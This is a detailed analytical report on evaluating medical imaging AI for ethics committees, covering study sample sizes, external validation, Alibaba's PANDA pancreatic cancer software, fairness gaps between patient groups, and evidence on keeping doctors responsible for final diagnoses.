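A percentage from a small test is uncertain. If software finds 95 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 89% to 98%, so the software could plausibly miss one cancer in nine. The interval narrows slowly as the test includes more cancers.

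| Cancers found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93% to 96% |

A committee that wants to be confident of a sensitivity above 90% should therefore ask for a study that includes about 200 cancers. In section 5.3, the Subcommittee tells committees to check whether the study design and sample size are scientifically reasonable, which gives them a reason to ask.

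If 1% of patients have cancer, a team would have to scan 20,000 people to collect 200 cases. Most teams instead gather scans of known cancers from hospital archives and add healthy people for comparison. This is a sensible way to measure sensitivity early on, but selection bias makes the software look more accurate than it will be in ordinary use.

*医学影像人工智能医疗器械临床试验统计学设计要点专家共识* (Guo Xiuhua, Li Wei et al., 2024) covers the statistical design of trials for imaging software, including comparison group, main outcome, sample size, blinding and handling of missing data. A committee with no statistician could use its headings as a checklist.

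### Testing on other machines, hospitals and populations

The Subcommittee wants software tested across machines, hospitals and populations. This goes further than its own definition of generalisation, which covers only new samples from "the same or a similar distribution". A model could meet that definition by doing well on new patients at the hospital that trained it, and still fail at a hospital in another city. Researchers should follow the stricter wording in section 5.2.

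Differences in how hospitals scan patients are one reason the software fails. Hospitals use different slice thicknesses, radiation doses and methods of turning the raw signal into an image, so the same nodule can look smooth on one machine and grainy on another. A radiologist hardly notices, but a model trained on smooth images may mistake grain for a sign of disease.

The mix of patients changes too. Precision falls automatically when the disease is rarer, as in the worked example. Sensitivity can also fall if patients at the new hospital come in earlier, when their tumours are smaller. The software may make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, and an overall average can hide the difference.

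The most troublesome cause is a shortcut, the kind of false clue that the Subcommittee warns of in synthetic data. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About a third of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network learned to recognise which institution an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that staff use to show left and right, and could use the institution to guess the diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

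Drops like this are common. Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 radiology algorithms in 2022 and found that 81% did worse on outside data than on their developers' own. About half scored at least 0.05 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and about a quarter at least 0.10 lower. These figures are old, and many of the algorithms were small research models. But in 2025, Zhu and colleagues still described a marked loss of performance across machines, populations and institutions as a main obstacle.

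A test is only external if the outside data played no part in building the model. If a developer tests at five hospitals, studies the errors and retrains the model on them, those hospitals can no longer provide an external test of the new version. Two branches of one hospital with the same scanners and labelling team also make a weak test, though the guidelines seem to accept it. The committee should ask for separate results from each site, because a good average can include one hospital where the software hardly works.

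The Subcommittee also wants repeatability tests, with the conditions and methods described well enough for others to get the same result. In practice, a team should report the model version, the threshold, the scanner settings and how it prepared the images, since resizing a scan differently can change some predictions. Publishing the model, as Alibaba has done with DAMO RADAR, helps more than any description because other hospitals can check it on their own patients.

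The best way to check measurement software is to scan the same person twice within a few minutes. If the software measures a nodule at 6 mm and then 7 mm, a doctor can't take 1 mm of growth over the next year as a sign of cancer.

### How far has Alibaba's pancreatic cancer software got?

In section 5.2, the Subcommittee lists four kinds of study: internal validation, external validation, prospective clinical trials and multi-centre real-world studies. Internal validation tests the model on patients from the same source as its training data. A prospective trial follows new patients under a plan fixed in advance. A real-world study covers ordinary patients in ordinary care. Together, the studies should show that the model brings patients "measurable" health gains.

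Alibaba's PANDA shows what each kind of study can add. The software is designed to detect pancreatic cancer on plain CT (without contrast dye), where early tumours are nearly invisible to doctors. The disease is a good target because most patients are diagnosed too late for surgery. Five-year survival in the United States is 13%, according to *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*.

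*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia et al., 2023) describes PANDA, a model trained on scans of 3,208 patients from one Shanghai centre. Because doctors couldn't see the tumours on the plain scans, they outlined them on contrast scans of the same patients, and a program transferred the outlines to the plain scans. Surgery confirmed the diseased cases, and two years of follow-up confirmed the healthy ones. The team also matched the scanner settings of the two groups so that the model couldn't use them to tell the groups apart.

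The table gives the original version's results for finding any abnormal growth or inflammation in the pancreas.

| Test | Patients | Share with pancreatic cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 291 in Shanghai | 37% | 94.9% | 100% |
| External | 5,337 at nine other centres | 51% | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Chest CT | 492 in Shanghai | 13% | 86.0% | 98.9% |
| Real-world, retrospective | 16,420 in Shanghai | 0.27% | 84.6% | 99.0% |

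The 100% specificity in the first row comes from only 116 healthy people, and no false alarms among 116 is compatible with a true specificity of about 97%. Cao and colleagues give the interval as 100% to 100%, which is too narrow.

PANDA performed well at the nine outside centres, which were in mainland China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic. Sensitivity and specificity both fell by less than two percentage points. PANDA did less well at naming the type of growth. Its overall accuracy rose slightly at the outside centres, from 79.6% to 81.4%, but its average accuracy across the eight types, counting each type equally, fell from 60.7% to 52.6%. Three-quarters of the outside patients with a growth had the most common cancer, so doing well on that type kept the overall figure high.

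The chest CT result is surprising because a chest scan often cuts off part of the pancreas. When the tumour was outside the scanned area, PANDA still flagged 75% of the cancers from indirect signs, such as a widened pancreatic duct.

In the real-world group, sensitivity dropped to 84.6%, mostly because PANDA missed small benign cysts. It flagged an abnormality in all 44 patients with pancreatic cancer and correctly identified the cancer in 95.5% of them. When it reported pancreatic cancer, it was right 56% of the time.

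That precision would be much lower in a general health check, because about one in 370 of these hospital patients had pancreatic cancer, compared with about one in 7,700 adults in general. Cao and colleagues expect a precision of about 10% in the general population, or 100 false alarms for 11 cancers. They note that this is still better than the 4.4% for mammography in breast cancer and the 3.8% for low-dose CT in lung cancer. They estimate that ten follow-up scans in Shanghai cost US$1,264 to US$1,685, which would be a modest price for finding one early cancer.

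The 10% estimate assumes a specificity of 99.9%, the figure that Hangzhou Net and most other reports quote. That figure comes from a test of an upgraded version, PANDA Plus, on a further 4,110 patients. It excludes false alarms in patients who turned out to have another disease in or near the pancreas. There is a reason to exclude these, since a doctor would want to know about the other disease, but they still lead to extra tests. The original version had a specificity of 99.8% for identifying cancer before any adjustment, which would give a precision of about 6% in the general population.

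Both real-world groups covered ordinary patients, but they came from the Shanghai centre that supplied the training data, and both studies used existing scans. The groups were therefore neither multi-centre nor prospective. The Subcommittee's list doesn't rule out such a design for a single study, so a committee should look at the design and not rely on the phrase "real-world".

### What happened when hospitals started using it

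A hospital in Ningbo, on China's east coast, has since run PANDA on new patients. According to The Decoder, PANDA had analysed 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts by January 2026. Doctors decided that about 300 of these patients needed follow-up and found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. About 2% of all alerts, and 8% of those followed up, therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. Both figures are below the 10% that Cao and colleagues expected, though some of the other alerts may have been for benign growths worth watching.

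Hangzhou Net reports that by early August the hospital had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers. Of these, 43 were early, and 38 patients had surgery intended to cure them. The two reports are hard to reconcile because together they imply about 60 cancers in the last 60,000 scans, after only two dozen in the first 180,000. The later total may include cancers that doctors already suspected, or cases confirmed after a delay. Neither report gives the number of cancers that PANDA missed, so readers cannot calculate its sensitivity in Ningbo.

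Outside researchers interviewed for The New York Times' *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* wanted more real-world data on whether the benefit of finding cancers early would outweigh the harm from false positives and unnecessary tests.

The most striking claim of benefit comes from a Shanghai trial in which, according to Hangzhou Net, 90% of patients in the screening group were alive after one year, compared with 49% in the control group. The newspaper doesn't give the number of patients or explain how the researchers formed the groups, and there seems to be no published paper on the result.

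Even with those details, survival after diagnosis would be a poor measure. Suppose a man is going to die of pancreatic cancer in June 2028. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis in December 2027, he survives six months. If software finds the tumour in December 2026, he survives eighteen months and counts as a one-year survivor, though he dies on the same day. Researchers call this lead-time bias. Early surgery may well have saved some of the patients in Shanghai, but the survival figures can't show how many.

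A better trial would randomly assign people or hospitals to use the software or not, then compare deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone in each group. The trials now registered are large but don't do this. Changhai Hospital in Shanghai is recruiting 400,000 people at five sites for a prospective observational study of PANDA on low-dose CT, according to Decentrialz, which reproduces trial registrations. At 13 cases per 100,000, only about 50 of them would have the cancer, so it is hard to prove a benefit for a disease this rare.

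A second trial, led by a hospital in Zhejiang, started with a stronger design. In its 2024 registration, *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model*, the researchers planned to assign radiologists at random to read scans with or without PANDA Plus and to record the patients' cancer stage, chances of surgery and survival. The later version on Syfrah, another site that copies registrations, has a single group of 100,000 participants, and doctors record the results of a newer model, PANDA Pro, in a second reading. This design can show how many cancers doctors missed at first, but without a comparison group it can't show whether finding them saved lives.

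The changes from PANDA to PANDA Plus and then PANDA Pro also make the evidence less applicable to the product. The team retrained the model on false alarms from the outside centres and the real-world patients, so the nine-centre results are no longer an external test of the later versions.

Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, rated PANDA's validation among the more mature in the field but found no study of imaging AI for this cancer that showed diagnosis at an earlier stage, more operations or longer survival. By August 2026, Alibaba's screening models had entered the Chinese regulator's fast track for innovative devices and received "breakthrough" status in the United States, according to ifeng Tech's *阿里巴巴达摩院推出肝癌AI模型* (2026). Both designations can speed up a regulator's review, but neither is an approval or proof that patients benefit.

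### Benefits that are easier to measure

Researchers can sometimes look for benefits without waiting years to count deaths. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) reports that Alibaba's liver cancer model was tested in a two-month prospective trial of more than 10,000 patients. The model helped doctors find 15 tumours they had overlooked, all of which had spread to the liver from elsewhere, and the patients' treatment changed as a result. A change in treatment is closer to a benefit than a high AUC is. But Xinhua doesn't report the number of false alarms, and some of the patients may have had cancer too advanced for the new treatment to help much.

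Speed is a good measure in emergencies. Alibaba also built a model that looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, on plain CT scans of patients who come in with back or stomach pain. LatePost reports that the model reduced the share of cases initially missed from 48.8% to 4.8% and the average time to diagnosis from 4.3 hours to 1.7. Patients can die within hours, so a faster diagnosis very probably saves some of them.

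The Subcommittee doesn't say which outcomes count as a measurable health gain or whether a study needs a comparison group. A committee could reasonably accept time to diagnosis as the outcome for a torn artery but require data on deaths, or at least on the number of advanced cancers, for a screening programme.

### How much marketed software has proved a benefit?

Probably only a small minority of products have been shown to benefit patients, though there is no reliable figure for China. In the best-known count, from 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 100 radiology AI products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence that went beyond accuracy to effects on doctors' decisions, treatment, patients' health or costs. Fewer still must have had a proven benefit to patients, since a product could be included in the 18 if a study showed only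 that doctors changed their minds.

The evidence had grown by 2025, when Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 173 products and found that about two-thirds had at least one peer-reviewed study. Most of that research still concerned accuracy. A Chinese hospital choosing a product today can therefore expect to find a published sensitivity and specificity, but may not find any research on whether patients do better.

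## How are errors that fall on some patients more than others found and corrected?

Developers can find uneven errors by calculating the software's results separately for each group of patients, such as children or people scanned on older machines. Correcting the errors is harder. More data or a different threshold can close some gaps, but a correction that works at one hospital often fails at another. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, no correction can close every gap at once. Under the guidelines, researchers should find and correct bias, but they can choose the method.

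### What the Subcommittee asks for

The Subcommittee wants researchers to look for bias at four stages, and it can enter at each of them. During collection, a Beijing hospital may gather hardly any scans of Tibetan children. During labelling, doctors may tend to overlook a disease in women, and a model trained on their labels will tend to overlook it too. During training, the program reduces the average error, so a group that supplies a tenth of the scans has only about a tenth of the influence. During evaluation, a good overall figure can hide poor results for a small group.

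Researchers should also establish ways to measure and monitor bias, update the algorithm when necessary, and keep bias from leading to discrimination against patients. The fairness principle mentions children, older people and patients with rare diseases, but not sex, ethnicity or region. The Subcommittee did not specify a measure of bias or an acceptable gap between patient groups, so a team could pick whichever measure makes its software look best.

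Suppose a test includes 1,000 patients with cancer, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The software finds 95% of the cancers in the majority (855) and 75% in the minority (75). Its overall sensitivity is high, at 93%, even though it is five times as likely to miss cancer in a minority patient as in a majority patient.

Small groups also make the gap uncertain. With only 20 cancers in the minority group, the 95% interval would run from 53% to 89%, and the team could hardly tell a serious problem from chance. A committee should ask both how large the gap was and how many patients in each group had the disease.

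The team also has to know which group each patient belongs to. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, used a public collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam in which only 49% of the test images had a usable record of the patient's sex and 69% lacked the patient's age. A Chinese hospital that deletes these details to protect privacy will create the same problem, so it should keep at least the patient's sex and a broad age band.

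### Three measures that conflict

The gap in sensitivity shows whose disease the software misses more often, and the gap in false alarms shows which healthy people it more often sends for unnecessary tests. The third measure, calibration, applies to software that reports a risk. The predicted risk should match the real one in every group, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains. Among patients with a reported risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should have the disease, whether they are young or old.

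A team usually can't close all three gaps if the disease is more common in one group. In this example, the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A, 20% have the disease | Group B, 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Found | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy people | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
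| Share of flagged people who have the disease | 69% | 32% |

As in the earlier screening example, flags are less reliable where the disease is rarer, so a flagged patient is probably ill in group A but probably healthy in group B. If the software reported a 69% risk for every flagged patient, it would badly overstate the danger for group B. The developer could make flags equally reliable by raising the threshold for group B, but the software would then miss more patients in that group who have the disease.

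*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a general proof for risk scores. In a group where a share p of people have the disease, let a be the average risk the software gives to ill people and b the average it gives to healthy people. If the software is calibrated, the average risk over the whole group must equal p:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

If the software treated ill people the same in both groups, and healthy people the same in both groups, a and b would not differ between the groups. The equation would then have to hold for both p = 0.2 and p = 0.05, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0. The software would have to give every ill person a risk of 100% and every healthy person a risk of zero. Any software that makes mistakes must therefore have some gap between the groups.

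A demand for "no bias" makes little sense without a specified measure of bias. When a tool decides which emergency scans a doctor reads first, differences in sensitivity between patient groups matter most, because patients the tool misses wait longer. Differences in false alarm rates deserve nearly as much attention when the tool screens healthy people.

### Who gets missed on chest X-rays

The best-known evidence of such errors comes from the United States. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling about 700,000 images and counted how often the models classified an ill patient as healthy. In the collection with the fullest records, from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and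 people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It also happened more often to Hispanic women than to white women.

The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models called them healthy too often rather than simply making more errors of every kind. In one of the three collections, men and people over 80 fared worst instead, though the figure for the over-80s came from only 37 images. Software had extracted the image labels from doctors' reports, so some of the bias may have come from the doctors or from that software.

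A model can also detect a patient's group when nobody has entered it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could identify patients' self-reported race. According to the review *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, this also worked on scans from other hospitals, and even on images too degraded for an expert to recognise as medical. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted race poorly from heart ultrasound and seemed to rely on other differences between the groups.

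Recognising a patient's group does no harm by itself, but a model may use the group as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models whose internal features contained more information about age or race tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. They then tried several corrections, including giving small groups more weight and removing information about the group. These worked well at the original hospital, where they could close a 20-point gap between young and old patients in missed cases of enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy.

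The corrections were much less reliable at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a disease and a patient characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at other hospitals, and in three more the link was weak. Closing the gaps in errors also worsened calibration between groups, as expected from the proof. A finding that software is fair at the developer's own hospital is therefore poor evidence that it will be fair at a hospital that wants to buy it.

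### Newer and more general models

General medical models still make more errors on some groups of patients than on others. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learns from X-rays paired with doctors' reports and needs no separate labels. On 666 X-rays, it was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. That sample is small for comparing groups, but on a much larger Spanish dataset, the model's miss rates for young adults and for people over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings.

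*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, August 2026) reports a result that helps in choosing a remedy. A gap between groups can arise because a model is worse at telling ill from healthy people in one group, which calls for a better model. It can also arise because one group's scores are higher overall, so that a shared threshold flags more of its members, ill and healthy alike. In that case, only the threshold needs to change.

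Researchers tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals. No model was significantly worse at telling ill from healthy people in any racial group, but some groups were small, so the test could have missed real differences of up to about 0.08 in AUC, a measure of that ability. In a typical model at one hospital, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. At the other hospital, the difference was 6. Sixty-four of the models were worse at telling ill from healthy people at some ages, which changing the threshold for flagging an X-ray won't fix on its own.

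The evidence of bias in general-purpose chatbots is weaker than it looks. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. It found statistically significant differences in 10 of 216 comparisons between races and concluded from this that the models are biased, but chance alone would produce about 11 at the usual 5% level. Because the images stayed the same, the experiment also couldn't show whether the models read some groups' scans less well.

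Developers have begun to combine such models with specialised imaging tools in "agents", which decide which tool to run. According to *DUCX* (2026), an audit of agents for chest X-rays, gaps between patient groups can come from which tools an agent chooses, the order in which it uses them, and how it reasons about the results. Testing each tool separately would miss some of these gaps.

### Which gaps matter in China?

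American racial categories are of little use in China, where differences between city and county hospitals, and between scanners, regions, ethnic groups and age groups, matter more. There is little Chinese evidence on most of these differences.

The best Chinese study concerns bone age, which doctors estimate from a hand X-ray to check a child's growth. *Potential of Artificial Intelligence for Bone Age Assessment in Iranian Children* reports that a 2021 system came within a year of the experts' estimate for 89% of Han children and 85% of Tibetan children. In *An artificial intelligence-based bone age assessment model for Han and Tibetan children*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 825 X-rays from Beijing and Lhasa to about 18,000 from public collections, and also gave the model each child's ethnicity. The model's average error was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.47 years for Han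 children and 0.46 for Tibetan children.

A model that is fair to Tibetans in Lhasa can still be less accurate in a remote county, as the team found when they tried theirs at a county hospital in Nyima, 4,500 metres up on the Tibetan Plateau. Its bone-age estimates were within a year for 89.5% of 256 Tibetan children there, compared with 97.7% in the first test. The errors were largest between the ages of 7 and 12. The 97.7% is probably too high, because the team had also used those test images for validation while building the model. But the Nyima children's bones were also further behind their age, by a year and a half on average, compared with less than half a year in the first test.

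The available data on adults show how often doctors report lung nodules, but not how often the software is wrong. *Trends and associations of pulmonary nodule detection rates in China, 2019–2023* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.6 million chest CT results from 23 hospitals, 17 of which used AI. In 2023, university and provincial hospitals reported nodules in about half of their outpatients, compared with about 23% at county hospitals. The county hospitals may have had healthier patients or may have missed nodules, and the study included only four of them.

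If nodules really are rarer in the counties, a larger share of the software's flags there will be false. If county doctors miss them, their reports are unreliable labels, and a test based on those reports would count some of the software's correct findings as false alarms.

Old scanners could matter even more, but there seems to be no good Chinese study of them. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study, shows how large the effect of equipment can be. It tested three AI systems on images from one maker's machines, using a threshold chosen on images from another's. With a threshold from Philips images, the systems found 13–33% fewer cancers on GE images. With a threshold from GE images, they found 11–33% more cancers on Philips images, but false alarms rose by 63–442%. A county hospital with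 a different brand of scanner from the developer's could see changes on that scale, and nobody would notice without a local test.

The effect of age depends on the task. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, told Zhang Fan that the risks of medical AI follow existing inequalities, and that older people struggle to benefit from it and have little say in its rules. That is a good reason to protect their access, but AI doesn't always perform worst for older patients. The three Swedish systems worked better for women over 70 than for women in their forties. The concern is clearer for children, because developers often have few scans of them. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that a tool validated on adults may misclassify children's lesions.

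### What each remedy costs

More data from the neglected group is usually the best remedy, and a few hundred local images can be enough, as with the bone-age model. Collecting them is slow, because someone has to find the patients, get consent and label the scans. Synthetic images take less work to obtain but can amplify bias, and the gains so far are modest. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, an initial round of training on synthetic images narrowed the widest gap in missed disease between groups defined by sex and race from 26 to 21 percentage points. Balancing the training data does not guarantee equal error rates either. Lotfinia and colleagues gave each race the same number of X-rays in the first round of training, and the gaps in false alarms remained.

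Reweighting needs no new scans. The training program counts an error on a minority patient more heavily, for example nine times as heavily if the majority is nine times as large. If the minority group is small, the model may learn the quirks of those patients instead of the disease. Reweighting helped at the original hospital in the 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, but *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* cites a comparison of ten correction methods on nine medical datasets in which none did significantly better than ordinary training.

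Separate thresholds are easy to set and need no retraining. In the cancer example, a lower threshold for the minority might raise its sensitivity from 75% to 90%, but with more false alarms in that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections. A threshold based on a few patients is unreliable, combining sex, age and race requires many thresholds, and race has no clear boundaries. These objections are strong for ethnicity but weak for equipment, because a hospital always knows which scanner it used and nobody suffers discrimination if each model of scanner has its own threshold.

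For rare diseases, a developer can lower the threshold for the disease itself. Pham and colleagues did this for five rare findings on the Vietnamese X-rays, and the average share of cases missed fell from 47% to 27%. But flags for these findings rose from about 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays, or some 580 in a test of 1,500 X-rays that contained only 56 such findings. A less extreme setting produced 18 flags per 100 X-rays and missed 31% of cases, which seems a better trade-off. The figures for individual diseases are very uncertain, as one had only three cases.

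Some ways of closing a gap help nobody. The developer in the cancer example could raise the threshold for majority patients until the software found only 75% of their cancers too. This would close the gap, but the software would miss cancer in 180 more people, and no minority patient would be better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many common fairness methods do it, making either every group or only the better-served groups worse off. The Subcommittee's request for a measure of bias doesn't rule it out, though the first principle, which puts patients' health first, is clearly a reason against it. An ethics committee can avoid the problem by asking for a minimum sensitivity in every group and a limit on false alarms, and by comparing each group's results before and after the correction.

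If none of this works, the developer can restrict the software to the patients for whom it has good results, such as adults. This prevents wrong results but leaves the excluded patients with whatever care they had before. In a county hospital without a children's radiologist, their scans may be read by a doctor who rarely reads children's scans. The Subcommittee wants everyone to share the benefits of the technology, so a restriction should come with a plan to collect the missing data. Until the restriction is lifted, the hospital should set the software to skip those patients' scans automatically, because a warning in the manual is easy to overlook.

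## Must a doctor make the final diagnosis?

The guidelines require a doctor to make the final diagnosis and allow software only to assist. The evidence supports this rule for most scans, because doctors remove many false alarms and catch some of the software's other mistakes. The evidence is weaker for narrow tasks such as clearing normal mammograms, where software alone has performed nearly as well as two radiologists. Doctors also reject correct advice from the software and accept wrong advice, and the explanations the Subcommittee asks for have so far done little to prevent either error.

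### What section 3.3 requires

The Subcommittee wrote in section 3.3 of the guidelines that the final diagnosis and treatment plan "must" (必须) come from a doctor who combines professional knowledge with the patient's particular situation. It used this word only one other time, in section 4.3, where it wrote that humans must bear ultimate responsibility for the technology.

A doctor who signs the software's report without looking at the scan doesn't meet this standard. Software may move urgent scans up the queue as long as a doctor still reads every scan, but it may not report a scan as normal with no doctor involved, because "no disease" is also a diagnosis.

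The Subcommittee wants humans to keep both control of medical care and responsibility for it. Control means that a doctor can stop an error before it harms a patient, and researchers can test how often doctors do this. Responsibility means that a person must answer for the decision. This requirement is a judgement about what patients are owed, which accuracy figures can't prove right or wrong.

Hou Dailun, the head of imaging at Beijing Chest Hospital, told China Daily that his department's lung software sometimes raises false alarms and judges the risk of nodules less accurately than radiologists do. He also said that the software should remain an assistant even if those weaknesses disappear.

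### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on doctors working with imaging software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026). The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

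*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises.

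| | With software | Two radiologists without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, with 82 cases with the software and 93 without, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show only that the software would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of their estimate was an 18% increase.

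Screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have harmed the patient. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers found.

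MASAI supports using software as an assistant, but it can't show whether the doctor was necessary, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), software alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (margin of error 93% to 104%), and one radiologist plus software found 4% more than two radiologists. But radiologists still discussed the flagged mammograms and decided which women to call back for more tests.

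### When doctors do worse than the software

In several studies, doctors improved with software but still did worse than the software alone. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 doctors from 17 countries. Each doctor read 60 prostate scans with and without software, in two sessions four weeks apart. The doctors' average AUC was 0.882 without software and 0.916 with it, while the software alone scored 0.947. Less experienced doctors gained about three times as much as experts.

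The comparison somewhat favours the software, because 286 of the 360 scans came from hospitals that had supplied its training data. The doctors had practised with it on only six cases, and with more experience they might have learned when to trust it.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a similar ranking for 11 radiologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 70% alone and 74% with software. The software alone scored 82%. When the researchers gave the radiologists' judgements to the software, it scored 84%, though that two-point gain could be due to chance.

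This pattern is common outside medicine too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. In an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, software didn't improve average performance. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both were based on the same image.

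Doctors can be much more accurate than the software when patients have rare diseases. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a fracture detector on children with brittle bone disease. In 86 cases, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. Most of these were fractures the software had missed. A majority of several radiologists is a stronger check than the one or two doctors who normally read a scan, but the result is still good evidence for keeping a doctor involved with rare diseases.

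There is less evidence from China. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes a prospective study in which one group of junior radiologists edited chest X-ray reports drafted by a system built with DeepSeek's technology, and another group wrote reports for the same patients from scratch. Experts gave the edited reports an average quality score of 4.37, compared with 4.11 for the others. The improvement is modest, and a better report doesn't always mean a better diagnosis. The Chinese evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a randomised trial of 1,058 patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found a precancerous growth in 29.1% of patients when they used software, compared with 20.3% when they didn't.

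### An example with 100 cancers

Having a doctor review the software's results can be worthwhile even if it means fewer cancers are found. In the earlier example of screening 10,000 people, the software flags 95 of 100 cancers and 990 healthy people. Suppose a doctor then wrongly dismisses a tenth of the correct flags, finds two of the five missed cancers, and removes four out of five false alarms.

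| | Software alone | Doctor with software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 95 | 87 or 88 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| Healthy people recalled for tests | 990 | 198 |
| Share of recalled people who have cancer | 9% | 31% |

Involving the doctor means missing seven or eight more cancers but recalling 792 fewer healthy people, or about 106 fewer for each extra cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on the next test. Many patients would accept 100 unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer if the next test is a quick ultrasound, but they might not if it is a lung biopsy, which can collapse the lung.

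The result is most sensitive to how often the doctor dismisses correct flags. The doctor would have to dismiss fewer than about one in 50 for the total number of cancers found to rise. Finding more of the missed cancers can't make up for the loss, because there are only five of them. If s is the software's sensitivity, d the share of correct flags that the doctor dismisses and r the share of missed cancers that the doctor finds, the doctor increases detection only when:

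r × (1 − s) > d × s

In this example, r is 0.4 and d is 0.1, so the doctor improves detection only if the software's sensitivity is below 80%. If the software finds 70 cancers, the same doctor would raise the total to 75. A doctor who improves detection with weaker software can therefore reduce it after an upgrade, even if the doctor is no worse at the job.

The benefit also shrinks if the software raises fewer false alarms. At a specificity of 99%, it would raise only 99, and the doctor would spare about 11 healthy people for each extra cancer missed.

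The comparison in the table is also slightly unfair to the software, because the developer can raise its threshold. If it then flagged 88 cancers and only 150 healthy people, it would find as many cancers as the doctor using software and cause fewer false alarms, so the doctor would no longer improve accuracy. A hospital should compare the doctor's results with the software's at several thresholds before deciding which does better.

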